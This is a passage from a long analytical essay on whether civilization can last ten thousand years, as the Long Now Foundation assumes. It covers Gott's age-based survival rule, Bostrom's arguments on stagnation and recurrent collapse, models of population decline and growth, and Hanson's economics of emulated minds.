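Brand's position is in between. He accepts that particular civilizations die all the time, but says that civilization as a practice has continued without a gap since the first cities. He also thinks today's global civilization is robust because it is complex. The historical record supports this less than it seems to, because when a regional civilization fell, others elsewhere carried on. If a single global civilization fell, there would be no others to do so.

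All these versions also assume that people, or beings much like them, remain in charge. The 1999 chapter addresses the main threat to this assumption in two sentences. Brand says that we needn't fear self-reinforcing processes "such as the Singularity", meaning runaway technological change, because "Such disruption can usually be isolated and absorbed." His only reason is the layers themselves, and he admits that fire or disease can sometimes upset a forest at every layer. The argument also depends on the slow layers staying slow. Culture changes slowly partly because people learn it as children and keep it for life, and laws change slowly partly because people have to argue about them. If machines did much of the thinking in those layers, the layers could speed up too, leaving little to absorb the disruption.

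The foundation has invited speakers to discuss the problem. Sterling gave a sceptical lecture in 2004. The Long Now Foundation's *The Singularity* (2004) describes the lecture as treating runaway technology as both a real threat and a "fond fantasy". In his 2007 talk, Vinge described what might happen if superhuman machines never came.

Vinge blamed software for their absence. In what he called the Age of Failed Dreams, programmers keep failing to make use of faster computers, and the failures grow more expensive. Buyers lose interest in better chips, manufacturers slow down, and research into new materials stagnates. Vinge imagined elderly nerds in care homes in 2040, asking what happened to the Singularity. So far, the opposite has happened with hardware, because AI developers have found uses for all the advanced chips they can buy.

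Vinge then described three ways history could go from there. In the Golden Age, population settles at around three billion, education spreads everywhere, and medicine keeps old people youthful. People who may be alive in 500 years have little need of a clock to make them care about that date. In a Return to MADness (MAD is mutually assured destruction), environmental stress pushes countries back into nuclear confrontation, and one "bad afternoon" sends the survivors back to the Stone Age, where they slowly die out. In the Wheel of Time, disasters and recoveries repeat, and the heroes are archaeologists and people who search old software for lost tools.

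Only the Golden Age, which Vinge thought less plausible than the Wheel of Time, has the unbroken institutions that the foundation's larger plans require. He also pointed out that we know little about cycles of collapse and recovery because we have only one human history to study, whereas doctors can follow thousands of people to learn which diets are dangerous. He therefore wanted self-sufficient settlements away from Earth, which would improve humanity's chance of surviving and, over many centuries, provide other histories to compare with Earth's.

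More recently, the Long Now Foundation's writers have mostly presented AI as something happening within human civilization. In 2024, Brand listed it with overpopulation, nuclear war and the Y2K computer bug among the dangers that people wrongly say are certain to end civilization. The foundation published several essays on AI in 2025, including one by Kim Carson, whose subtitle says that the real revolution is "redefining our purpose and ourselves", and one by Taras Grescoe, whose subtitle says that AI is changing the study of ancient history but that human ingenuity remains essential. Brand is right that a serious danger isn't a certain one, but AI could upset the Long Now's assumption without destroying civilization, simply by changing who makes the decisions.

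### What the oldest institutions can teach

Rose, who managed the clock project for more than twenty years, thinks the machine was the easy part. People have found objects ten thousand years old, but no institution has lasted nearly that long. The oldest that Rose mentions is the Catholic Church, at almost 2,000 years, and universities go back about 1,000. Most of the oldest surviving companies he looked at provide services, such as family-run hotels, and probably a third of those more than 500 or 1,000 years old have something to do with wine, beer or sake.

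He finds two more models in nature. A bristlecone pine can live for 5,000 years because its wood is almost as hard as rock. When a manzanita bush dies, its roots send up a ring of new bushes with the same DNA, and some of these rings may be 40,000 or 50,000 years old. The manzanita is closer to Brand's claim that civilizations die while civilization continues, but a foundation that wants to survive under its own name has to be more like the pine.

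Studies of old institutions can mislead because they leave out the ones that failed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there were 9,000 breweries and 1,000 other companies in 1500, and that 30 of the breweries and 60 of the others still exist. A brewery had one chance in 300 of surviving, while another company had about one in 17. Yet a third of the survivors are breweries, which could make it look as if brewing helps a company last. To learn what makes institutions last, a researcher would need to know how many of each kind were founded, and Rose's survey covers only organizations that still exist. The survey shows that an institution can last one or two thousand years, but not how to found one that will, and going from two thousand years to ten thousand is pure extrapolation.

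### Gott's argument from age

Another way to estimate how long something will last uses only its age. In *A grim reckoning*, the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott (1997) describes visiting the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. The date of his visit was not special, so he reckoned there was a 50 per cent chance that he was seeing the Wall during the middle half of its life. At the start of that period, a quarter of its life would be over and its future would be three times as long as its past. At the end, its future would be a third as long as its past. The Wall therefore had an even chance of standing for between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it fell after 20.

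In general, if f is the fraction of a thing's lifetime that has already passed,

future = past × (1 − f) / f

If the fraction of a civilization's lifespan that has already passed is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, there is a 95 per cent chance that it lies between 0.025 and 0.975. Within those limits, the civilization's future is between 1/39 and 39 times as long as its past. For a civilization 10,000 years old, that means between 256 and 390,000 more years.

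The physicist Carlton Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, gives another form of the same rule:

chance of lasting at least Y times its present age again = 1 / (1 + Y)

When Y is 1, the chance is one half. Gott's rule therefore gives civilization even odds of lasting as long as the clock is meant to, which is close to the foundation's assumption that we are in the middle. But the answer depends heavily on what one chooses to count:

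| What has lasted | Age in years | 95 per cent range for its future, in years | Chance of 10,000 more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Long Now Foundation | 30 | 0.8 to 1,170 | 0.3% |
| Industrial economies | about 250 | 6 to 9,750 | 2% |
| Universities | about 1,000 | 26 to 39,000 | 9% |
| The Catholic Church | about 2,000 | 51 to 78,000 | 17% |
| Civilization since farming began | about 10,000 | 256 to 390,000 | 50% |
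| *Homo sapiens* | about 200,000 | 5,100 to 7.8 million | 95% |

The rule gives a recognisable civilization about one chance in forty of lasting ten thousand years if it has to be industrial, but a very high chance if any group of living humans counts.

Gott has tested the rule on groups of cases. Of the 44 plays and musicals running on and off Broadway on the day he published it in 1993, 36 had closed by 1997, all within the predicted range. He also followed the 313 world leaders in power that day and reports a success rate of 94.55 per cent, almost exactly the rate the rule predicts. The rule evidently works for a large group of things observed on an arbitrary date, but that doesn't make it a good guide to a single case we know more about.

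Caves gives the example of a woman celebrating her fiftieth birthday. Gott's rule gives her a one in two chance of living past 100 and a one in three chance of living past 150. Gott agrees that statistics on human lifespans predict an individual's lifespan better, and recommends his rule where no such statistics exist, as with the human race. Caves objects more broadly that learning how long something has lasted only rules out shorter lifetimes, and that the rest of the prediction has to come from what we know about the things that could end it.

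If civilization faces the same risk of ending every year, its age does not affect how much longer it is likely to last, just as an unstable atom's age does not affect when it will decay. With a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, the chance of surviving another ten thousand years is about 0.005 per cent. With a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, it is 37 per cent. For an even chance, the risk would have to be about 1 in 14,400 a year. Civilization's survival over the past ten thousand years suggests that the risk was low, but nobody had nuclear weapons for nearly all of that time.

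Gott's rule also requires that the moment of observation not be special. He says wedding guests can't use it to predict how long the marriage will last, because they have come to see it begin. The present may be special too, since the world economy now doubles in about two decades instead of nine centuries. Gott replies that most people are born in crowded centuries, which produce many discoveries, so most people should expect to live in remarkable times. This is reasonable, but it weakens his estimate for civilization. His range of 256 to 390,000 years depends on a person's lifetime being a random sample of civilization's years, which it isn't if people are concentrated in the crowded centuries.

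He has a separate answer to people who expect intelligent machines to extend our future. If such machines were going to flourish for a billion years, nearly all the thinkers who ever lived would come after their invention, so it would be very surprising for us to be among the few who lived before it. By the same reasoning, the first farmers would have concluded that their way of life was unlikely to support billions of people. They would have been wrong, although most of the people who ever used the argument might still be right. The argument also assumes that we should think of ourselves as a random pick from all minds, including machines, which isn't obvious.

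Gott's range, even if correct, does not show how civilization would end. It could collapse, or it could change so deeply that nobody would call the result the same civilization. The Long Now's vision requires civilization to avoid both outcomes for ten thousand years, and Bostrom argues that avoiding both becomes less likely as the period gets longer.

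## Stagnation, population decline and repeated collapse

A civilization stagnates when its technology stops advancing, whatever its population or living standards. Its population declines when each generation is smaller than the last, which can happen while technology is still improving, as in Japan today. It collapses when it loses the institutions and skills that hold it together. If every recovery ends in another collapse, Bostrom calls the pattern recurrent collapse. One of these problems can lead to another, but an argument that rules out one may not rule out the others.

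### The case against a permanent plateau

Bostrom thinks technology is unlikely to level off forever within the human band. If it stopped near today's level, humanity would have reached its final condition during the fastest change in its recorded history, which would be a strange coincidence. A plateau somewhat above today's level avoids the coincidence, but something would still have to stop technology there, and Bostrom finds none of the possible causes adequate.

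The laws of nature might rule out conditions much better than today's, but Bostrom sees no sign of this. It wouldn't take much to go beyond the human range. A person who kept the death rate of a 20-year-old could expect to live about a thousand years, twice the lifespan he counts as posthuman.

The necessary technologies might be too hard to develop. But if the work consists of many steps that are each feasible, difficulty only delays their development.

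*Complexity barriers.* Some systems might be so complex and so intolerant of error that nobody could build them by trial and error or from separately tested parts. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that safety mechanisms can make a complex system more dangerous by adding new ways for it to fail. Hiring more guards, for example, gives an attacker more insiders to recruit. But a complexity barrier would have to block biotechnology, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence and every other route, because one open route would be enough to get around it.

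Humanity might choose to give up technological development. Enough people would first have to want this, but nearly every country now pursues such development. The ban would then have to reach every government and underground group and last for tens of thousands of years, and the means of enforcing it must not themselves create a posthuman condition. Bostrom allows that a very stable regime with strong surveillance powers might manage this, so he considers a lasting plateau somewhat more likely than endless collapse.

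This is a strong case that technology can advance further, but a weaker one that people will keep advancing it. In 2007, Bostrom expected the world's population to reach just over nine billion by 2050, and he did not consider that there might eventually be too few people to do the research.

### How quickly a population can shrink

A population keeps its size in the long run if women have an average of about 2.1 children. The UN Population Division, in *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), put the world average at 2.3, down from 3.3 in 1990. It expects world population to rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. It puts the chance of a peak this century at 80 per cent, up from around 30 per cent a decade earlier. Some countries will shrink long before the world does. The UN projects that China's population will fall from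 1.4 billion to 633 million by 2100, according to AP's *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion*.

The population peak may come sooner. In *Terra Incognita* (August 2026), the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick use recent birth registrations to calculate that world fertility in 2026 is at most 2.19, compared with the UN's projection of 2.23. They put the world's true replacement level at about 2.20, so fertility may already be just below it. They expect the population to peak at about nine billion around 2056, according to Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*. They admit that a gap of 0.01 is well within the possible error, but the trend is clearer. Fertility has been falling in 219 of the 236 countries and territories they studied, and none of those declines is levelling off, according to the abstract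 in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026).

Fertility a little below replacement has large effects over time. Suppose that women everywhere had 1.5 children each, and that replacement stayed at 2.1. Each generation would be 1.5 / 2.1, or about 71 per cent, as large as the one before. Starting from ten billion,

population after n generations = 10 billion × (1.5 / 2.1)ⁿ

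This gives 7.1 billion people after one generation, 5.1 billion after two, 3.6 billion after three and 0.95 billion after seven. If a generation lasts 30 years, seven generations take about 210 years, an average decline of 1.1 per cent a year. The real fall would start later, because large generations born earlier would still be alive. The assumed fertility isn't extreme, since Thailand's was 0.87 in 2025 and Colombia's 1.01.

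After 69 generations, or roughly two thousand years, the formula gives a population of less than one person. Steady decline, like steady growth, therefore cannot continue indefinitely. A civilization that lasts as long as the Long Now's clock must at some point bring its fertility back up to replacement level.

In *After the Spike* (2025), the economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso argue that governments should aim for a stable population without coercing anyone to have children. The spike in the title is the shape of world population on a long timeline, which shoots up within a few centuries and may fall just as steeply. Spears and Geruso also argue that depopulation will not solve climate change, because the world has to cut emissions within decades, when the population will still be close to its peak.

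### Jones's empty planet

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth*, asks what happens to living standards as people disappear. In his model, as in Kremer's, ideas come from people. If N is the number of people and A the stock of ideas, the simplest version says

growth rate of A = α × N

where α is a constant that measures how much each person contributes. A steady population produces steady growth in ideas and in income per person. But if the population shrinks by 1 per cent a year, so does the growth rate, and both halve about every 69 years. All the growth still to come then adds up to a finite amount:

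final income / present income = e^(g / η)

Here g is the present growth rate of income per person, and η is the rate at which the population shrinks. If both are 1 per cent, the exponent is 1 and income levels off at about 2.7 times its present level. Living standards stagnate while the population falls towards zero, which Jones calls the Empty Planet result, after a 2019 book by Darrell Bricker and John Ibbitson.

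The result is worse if ideas get harder to find as the stock of them grows, which is what the evidence suggests. Jones adds a parameter β for how quickly this happens. In the version where doubling the number of people doubles the flow of ideas,

final income / present income = (1 + βg / η)^(1/β)

Case studies by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues suggest that β is about 3. With the same growth rates as before, the formula gives the cube root of 4, or about 1.6, so people would end up about 60 per cent richer than today. Another reading of the same studies puts the gain at about 90 per cent.

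The result depends on the population continually declining. In Jones's model, even a small constant population keeps producing ideas, so its income rises without limit, though ever more slowly. Jones also assumes that knowledge is never lost. If it decayed at a constant rate, a shrinking population would grow poorer. This has happened on a small scale. Kremer noted that the people of Tasmania lost technologies over thousands of years.

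Jones also finds that a government can wait too long to reverse population decline. Parents don't take into account that their children's ideas will benefit everyone else, so they have fewer children than would be best for society. In his numerical example, the population shrinks by 0.5 per cent a year when the best policy would have it growing by 1.16 per cent. As people become scarce relative to the stock of knowledge, one more person's ideas add less and less to it. Once productivity growth drops below about 0.1 per cent a year, even an ideal policy lets the population keep shrinking. By Jones's equations, an economy whose productivity now grows by 1 per cent a year would take about 240 years to reach that point.

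Not everyone thinks that low fertility is bad for the economy. *Experts*, an article for the campaign group Population Connection (Nater, 2026), describes a letter by the demographers Guillaume Marois and Wolfgang Lutz and an essay by the economist Adair Turner, which all see possible benefits. In Japan, the obvious test case, output grew by only 0.79 per cent a year from 1991 to 2023, compared with 2.60 per cent in America, according to Qazinform's report on *Terra Incognita*. Growth per working-age adult was much closer, at 1.33 per cent in Japan and 1.73 per cent in America.

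Japan shows that a country can have few children and still raise output per worker. This doesn't refute Jones, because the Japanese can use ideas from anywhere. His model depends on the combined population of all the countries that produce ideas, which hasn't yet shrunk. The world could also make better use of the people it has. For Our Posterity's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers* quotes a passage on how many talented researchers the world has missed because China and India were poor and because barriers discouraged women from inventing. These gains could be large, but they come only once. A tenfold rise in the share of people doing research would make up for a tenfold fall in population, but in the example above the population falls that far in only seven generations.

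### Hanson's forecast

In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson's default forecast is an economic decline and a pause in innovation that begin in about 40 years and last for several centuries. He admits that he used to mock science fiction in which technology hardly changes for that long. He expects insular groups that have many children, such as the Amish and Orthodox Jews, to then repopulate the world. Refusing new technology would normally put them at a disadvantage, but it matters little when nobody is inventing any. Hanson compares them to the early Christians, who had many children and came to dominate a declining Roman Empire. He finds the prospect horrifying, because these groups would probably discard much of what people now value.

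Hanson's forecast of a pause in innovation is hard to reconcile with his earlier claim that cheap ems will arrive within perhaps a century. If innovation stops in 40 years, ems must arrive either before then or after the pause ends. He calls human-level AI before the pause an "off chance".

Jones's model supports a slower version of this story, in which growth fades as the population shrinks rather than stopping when the decline begins. Even if population peaks around 2056, it will be slightly larger then than it is now. Hanson's version requires a shrinking economy to discourage innovation far more than the loss of people alone would, and in this post he asserts this without arguing for it.

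### Selection, policy and machines

Hanson's forecast about insular groups also gives the main reason to doubt that population will fall forever. If some groups keep having many children and most of those children stay, their share of the population grows until the total rises again. For this reason Hanson, in *The Insular Fertile Future*, considers extinction through low fertility unlikely. *Retrospective on Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that there were about 5,000 Amish in 1920 and 280,000 in 2013, although many had left. That is growth of 4.3 per cent a year, which doubles their number every 16 years. If it continued, there would be ten billion Amish by about 2255. Growth is unlikely to continue at that rate for so long, but the calculation shows that selection can work about as fast as the decline it would have to reverse.

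Whether these groups can keep growing is less certain. Jabberwocking's *I don’t think the Amish are the future of America* attributes their high fertility to keeping women at home and poorly educated. If that is right, the groups may find it harder to keep their daughters as their populations grow and have more contact with outsiders. Religion alone may not be enough to sustain growth, since Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect very religious societies to sustain about 1.8 children per woman, which is below replacement.

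A world of Amish-like groups would have the widespread unwillingness to innovate that Bostrom found so hard to explain, but that unwillingness would be difficult to maintain. Once there were billions of people again, any group that accepted new technology would gain an advantage, and Hanson's reason why groups lose so little by refusing it would no longer apply. Selection therefore makes a long pause in innovation more plausible than a permanent one.

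Governments could also try to raise fertility directly. Hanson thinks large enough payments to parents would work, and that governments could finance them with debt at no cost to themselves. He doubts elites would accept the consequences, such as earlier marriage and less schooling. The record so far is poor. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, distinguish between the births in a given year and the number of children that women born in the same period have over their lives. Annual births can recover when women who postponed having children catch up, but only the lifetime number determines how large the next generation will be. They conclude that no society that made raising very low birth rates a priority has ever restored replacement fertility for good (quoted in Sex, Drugs and Economics, 2026). This is good evidence against the usual policies,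 whose effects have mostly been modest, but weaker evidence against payments much larger than any government has tried.

The remaining reply is that research may stop depending on the number of people. Jones says that his results are not a forecast, and that AI could help us produce enough ideas for living standards to keep rising as the population falls. In his equation, N matters only because people produce the ideas. If machines produced them too, growth would depend on the combined effort of people and machines, which could rise while the number of people fell. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick also say that AI could change the outlook they describe. AI would keep living standards rising, but it would not reverse the population decline unless richer people chose to have more children. Jones mentions another possibility, that medicine might reduce mortality so much that the population grows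 despite low fertility.

### Collapse and recovery

A long pause could be dangerous even if people remained comfortable. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill compares humanity to a climber on a cliff without ropes, who will tire and fall if she stays where she is. A civilization might stall after inventing terrible weapons but before inventing defences against them. If the chance of catastrophe were 1 in 1,000 each year, the risk over a 500-year pause would be about 39 per cent.

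In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), the archaeologist Joseph Tainter offered a general explanation of why societies fall. As Bostrom summarises it, societies solve problems in securing food, energy and other resources by becoming more complex, adding officials, roads, soldiers and colonies. These additions bring large returns at first, then smaller ones, until the burden of further complexity outweighs its benefits. A society that can't scale back then becomes likely to collapse. Rome was one of Tainter's main examples. Its early conquests paid for themselves in plunder, but once the expansion ended, the empire had to fund its armies and administrators with higher taxes and debased coins.

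The geographer Jared Diamond puts more weight on environmental damage, such as deforestation and exhausted soil. He warns that people may accept a slow decline they would have resisted if it had been sudden. But every collapse he and Tainter describe was local. A global collapse would need a new kind of threat, such as nuclear war, or a world so interconnected that one failure spreads everywhere.

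Bostrom finds it hard to think of a plausible collapse that people would survive but could never recover from. MacAskill agrees that recovery is likely. If a catastrophe killed 99 per cent of people, about 80 million would be left, with libraries, tools and crops that farmers have improved over thousands of years. He worries more that survivors might not find enough easily mined coal, which powered the first industrial revolution, to power another. This is one reason he wants to leave coal in the ground.

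Collapse can repeat forever only if its cause brings down every advanced civilization, whatever its circumstances, without ever killing everyone, and if no civilization learns to prevent it. These conditions are hard to combine. Tainter's mechanism doesn't meet them, because some later civilization might learn to scale back in time. Nuclear war doesn't obviously meet them either, since one war might kill everyone, or one civilization might get rid of the weapons.

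Bostrom adds an argument from probability. Suppose that in each cycle there is a chance p that civilization escapes the pattern, either by dying out or by rising into a posthuman condition. Then

chance of still cycling after n cycles = (1 − p)ⁿ

If the pattern of repeated collapse has a 5 per cent chance of breaking in each cycle, the chance that it continues falls to about a half after 14 cycles and to 0.6 per cent after 100. This chance approaches zero as the number of cycles grows, so the pattern eventually breaks with probability one.

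The chance of escape can shrink from cycle to cycle without changing this result, as long as it doesn't shrink too fast. If it is 1/2 in the first cycle, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third and so on, the chance of still cycling after n cycles is 1/(n + 1), which also approaches zero. If it shrinks faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the chance of still cycling never falls below a half. If a world used up more of its coal in every recovery, rising above the human band might get harder each time. But its risk of extinction would be no lower, so its total chance of escape would probably not shrink to zero.

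The argument proves that the cycle ends, but not when. If each cycle takes a thousand years and offers a 5 per cent chance of escape, there is a 60 per cent chance that civilization will still be rising and falling ten thousand years from now. Vinge's Wheel of Time could therefore last longer than the Long Now's clock, which is designed to run for ten thousand years.

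## The Age of Em: an economy of copied human minds

Falling birth rates threaten growth because a new worker takes about twenty years to raise and train. In the economy Hanson describes in *The Age of Em*, a factory can make a trained worker as fast as it can make a computer. Because an em is software, anyone with suitable hardware can load a copy of a good engineer, and the copy can start work the same day. Hanson asks what would happen to wages, growth and daily life if such copying were cheap.

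### What Hanson assumes

Hanson (1994) described the idea long before the book, in *If Uploads Come First*. He supposed that designing intelligence from scratch might be one of the hardest tasks people ever attempt. In that case, computers as powerful as a brain would exist well before anyone knew how to program them to think. Copying a brain might avoid the problem, because it takes far less understanding. He later explained why to the science journalist John Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*. To move an old program to a new computer, an engineer can work out what the program does and rewrite it, or she can make the new computer imitate the old one and run the program unchanged, without knowing how it works. To copy a brain, she would need to know how each type of cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, but not how the cells together produce thought.

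Given this ignorance, Hanson's central assumption is that people can copy an em, save it, delete it or run it at a different speed, but can barely redesign it. *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* (Hanson, 2012) treats each em as a black box. Nobody can take out the part that plays music and use it alone, or merge two copies whose experiences have diverged. The book allows a limited set of small changes, which Hanson calls tweaks.

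He also assumes that other kinds of AI are less than halfway to human ability when ems arrive, which leaves plenty of work for ems. The next section discusses whether this is likely.

Finally, Hanson assumes competitive markets and light regulation, because he thinks economists predict best under these conditions and that they give a baseline for judging what any regulation would change. He isn't predicting that governments will leave ems alone. He also skips the confusion of the first months and describes the world once it has settled down.

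Hanson then applies ordinary research findings one at a time. Studies of mental fatigue, for example, suggest that performance drops by about 0.1 per cent for each minute of work and recovers by 1 per cent for each minute of rest. A worker therefore needs to rest for roughly a tenth of the day, taking a break every hour or two. Because an em has a human brain's habits, Hanson concludes that many em tasks will last about an hour.

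### Why wages fall

Hanson's 1994 example is a contract lawyer who has become an em. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her, which would have to find its own job. She agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living on the wages available. The copy needs no savings, because a lender can buy its hardware and collect the debt from its earnings. Further copies are worth making as long as lawyers earn more than the lowest income she would accept. Each copy lowers the wage by adding to the supply of lawyers.

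Most ems might refuse these terms, but one willing lawyer can supply enough copies to meet demand. The wage drops towards the lowest that any capable em will take. There are more contract lawyers than ever, a large share of them copies of her, and many of the earlier ones are out of work.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a human accountant earns $60,000 a year, and that the computer, power and cooling for an em accountant cost $5,000. The first em charges $50,000 and makes $45,000 after costs. That profit attracts investors, who pay for more copies, and the copies charge less to compete for clients. At $20,000, a copy still earns $15,000 more than it costs, so investors keep paying for copies until the wage is close to $5,000. By then, a human who needs $15,000 a year for food and rent has left the trade. If better chips later cut the running cost to $500, the wage falls too.

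In the book, Hanson estimates that once 1,000 scanned humans compete for jobs and engineers have found 1,000 useful tweaks, almost all wages are within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. In the example, that means a wage between $5,000 and $20,000. He points out that most people before the industrial era also lived near subsistence, and that poor ems need not be hungry, ill or dirty, since a pleasant virtual room costs very little to run.

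Competition also does not make ems as poor as possible. In the 1994 essay, a lineage loses its share of the world's wealth if it refuses to copy itself or if it makes copies for the pleasure of having them. The lineages that come to dominate spend money, including on leisure, only where it pays off in the long run.

Machines have been replacing workers for two centuries, yet wages have risen. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* models how this could happen and how wages could later fall. In the model, doing one kind of job better makes all the others more valuable, so when computers do a few jobs, the wages of people doing the rest go up. As computers get cheaper, they take over more jobs. Once they do nearly all of them, little human work is left for them to make more valuable. Wages then fall almost as fast as the price of computers, unless people keep some jobs where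 their advantage is practically unlimited.

The change can come quickly. Suppose people's advantage over computers is three times greater in a hard-to-automate job (harder than 75 per cent of jobs) than in an easy one (harder than 25 per cent). If computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows by 22 per cent a year, machines go from doing a quarter of the jobs to three-quarters in four years. A long record of rising wages is therefore weak evidence that they will keep rising.

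### Why growth speeds up

Let Y be output, K the stock of machines and buildings, L the amount of labour and A the level of technology. A standard formula for output is

Y = A × Kᵃ × L^(1 − a)

where a, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much output depends on capital. Take a as one third. If the number of workers is fixed, doubling K multiplies output by 2 to the power of one third, or only about 1.26. Extra machines add less and less because there aren't enough people to use them.

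In an em economy, capital can buy labour. Let W be the value of all capital, including the computers that run ems, and let c be the cost of the hardware for one em. Output is highest when a fraction a of W goes into ordinary capital and the rest goes into em hardware, so K = aW and L = (1 − a)W / c. Putting these into the formula gives

Y = A × (aW)ᵃ × ((1 − a)W / c)^(1 − a) = B × W

where B stands for everything that doesn't change as W grows. The two powers of W add up to one, so twice the capital now produces twice the output, however much there already is.

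If the economy reinvests a share s of its output, and wear and tear is small, capital grows at the rate s × B and

doubling time = ln 2 / (s × B)

B is the value of new goods that each dollar of capital produces per unit of time. Growth therefore depends on how long factories and their em workers take to produce their own value in new factories and ems. If that takes two months, B is 0.5 a month. An economy that reinvests 70 per cent of its output then grows by 35 per cent a month and doubles in about two months. One that reinvests 25 per cent, roughly the share the world invests today, doubles in five and a half months.

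Running ems faster makes little difference to how much labour a dollar buys. An em at a thousand times human speed does a thousand times the work but costs about a thousand times as much to run.

Hanson estimates that today's factories and machine shops take one to three months to produce machines equal in quantity and value to their own. He also cites a 3D printer that could print half of its own parts in about three days. If the other half took ten times as long, the printer could copy itself in five weeks. Based on these figures and his extrapolation from past growth modes, he chose a doubling time of one month for the rest of the book.

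His formal model gives a much slower result. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, steady growth works out as

growth rate = (t + h × n + m × p) / (1 − k − m)

Here t is the growth rate of general technology, n that of the human population, and p the rate at which computers get cheaper. The shares h, k and m measure how much output depends on human labour, ordinary capital and computers. Hanson sets h at 0.25, k at 0.5 and m at 0.02, with technology growing at 1 per cent a year, population at 1.5 per cent, and computer prices halving every two years (p is about 0.35). Output then grows by 0.0207 / 0.48, or 4.3 per cent a year, and doubles every 16 years. When machines can replace workers, the 0.25 moves from h to m. Growth rises to 0.104 / 0.23, or 45 per cent a year, and output doubles every 18 months. If customers still want people for some services, so that h falls only to 0.05,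 doubling takes 27 months.

Hanson calls these figures conservative. The model assumes that doubling every input less than doubles output, and that technology improves no faster in a fast-growing economy. But the large gap between 18 months and one month depends on the claims that almost every input can be copied and that factories can copy them about as fast as they make machines today. Standard growth theory supports a large speed-up much better than it supports monthly doubling.

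The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's at George Mason University, rejects even the slower figure. In a series of posts about the book on the economics site Econlib (2016), he wrote that the world economy faces hundreds of bottlenecks, including zoning, natural resources, good locations and any task that ems turn out to be bad at. Faster growth would require overcoming them ever more quickly. He said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the present growth rate, and he put the chance that they would lead to monthly doubling at no more than one in a million. Hanson replied that the same argument would have ruled out farming and industry. He said that obstacles delayed both eras until people overcame them, and that a city or nation that cleared them first could come to dominate the world. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asked in a comment on Econlib which part of the infrastructure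 no possible technology could double within a year.

A bottleneck matters less when something else can substitute for the scarce input. Suppose land, which nobody can copy, has a 5 per cent share in a formula like the one above. Each doubling of the other inputs then lowers the growth rate by about 3 per cent, so it takes 20 doublings to halve it. With a 20 per cent share, it takes five. Shortages like these would slow an em economy during its first year without stopping it. But the formula applies only if builders can make up for scarce land with taller buildings and better machines. If a new power station needs a permit that takes six months, a billion extra ems can't substitute for it.

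So Caplan's objection is serious against a doubling time of one month but much weaker against one of a year or two. If he is right about growth, the em era could last for decades, and human investors would get rich slowly. Wages would still fall because ems would still be cheap to copy, but they would fall only as fast as factories could supply the hardware.

### Clans, spurs and speeds

All the copies of one original human form a *clan*. Employers could hire any number of copies of the best worker for each job, so Hanson expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans. Their members would be about as exceptional as today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic champions. Each clan would go by a single name, such as John. People who knew other Johns would already know a new John's temperament and early life, much as everyone in a band of foragers knew everyone else. Members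 would trust their clan more than people now trust their families, and would borrow, bargain and take part in politics through it.

A *spur* is a copy that an em makes of itself at the start of a working day and that retires or ends when the day is over. Spurs do most of the work. They cut costs by a factor of two or three, though whatever they learn is lost. Hanson's example is a plumber who makes a thousand copies of himself each morning. Each copy does a two-hour job, then all but one of them end, and that one takes the rest of the day off. The surviving plumber remembers years of two-hour workdays and free afternoons, although his copies together did 2,000 hours of plumbing each day.

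To a present-day reader this looks like killing 999 plumbers a day. Hanson expects ems to think of it more as forgetting what happened at a party. This is partly due to selection, since people who dread ending as a spur make few spurs and lose the work. Employers would also copy whole teams together, so that friends and couples start, work and stop at the same time.

Speed sets the layout of this world. A signal takes time to travel, and a fast em notices delays that a person wouldn't, so fast ems have to live close together to hold a normal conversation. An em with a robot body also needs a smaller one, because short limbs can move quickly enough to keep up with its thoughts. The distances here are Hanson's, and the other columns are simple arithmetic:

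| Speed relative to a human | How long a calendar month feels | Farthest apart for a natural virtual meeting | Height of a matching body |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 month | Anywhere on Earth | 1.7 m |
| 16 | 16 months | 1,000 km | 11 cm |
| 256 | 21 years | 60 km | 7 mm |
| 1,000 | 83 years | 15 km | 1.7 mm |

Hanson's typical em runs at a thousand times human speed. For such an em, an economy that doubles every month takes about 83 subjective years to double, so the em sees less change in its working life than a modern person does. An hour's flight lasts 40 subjective days, so ems travel by sending their data over a communication line, or they stay at home. Most live in a few enormous cities packed with hot hardware, where cooling pipes take up about half the volume. Faster ems have higher status and tend to live near the centre, although the very fastest are often on the outskirts. In a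 firm of 341 people with four subordinates to each boss, one manager running 21 times faster could replace the top 21, which would remove the need for meetings among them.

A typical em has a subjective age of 50 or more, works perhaps 12 hours a day and is more likely to be religious than people in rich countries are now. Children are rare because copying a trained adult is cheaper. After a few subjective centuries, a mind becomes too set in its ways to compete and has to retire, which is cheap if it runs slowly. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander calculates that if full speed costs $100 a year, a thousandth of full speed costs 10 cents, which $10 invested at 1 per cent would cover indefinitely. The danger is political, because a war could destroy the hardware at any point, and an em era of two calendar years would pass in less than one of this retiree's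 days.

A forecast this detailed must be wrong in many particulars. Caplan complains on Econlib that the reasoning isn't rigorous. Alexander notes that Hanson spends two pages on how ems might swear. He also notes that Hanson cites a 1900 article by the engineer John Watkins as an example of successful long-range forecasting, though by Alexander's count only eight of its 28 predictions were even somewhat correct. Hanson claims only that, if his main assumptions hold, he expects his analysis to be useful in at least 30 per cent of the situations that arise.

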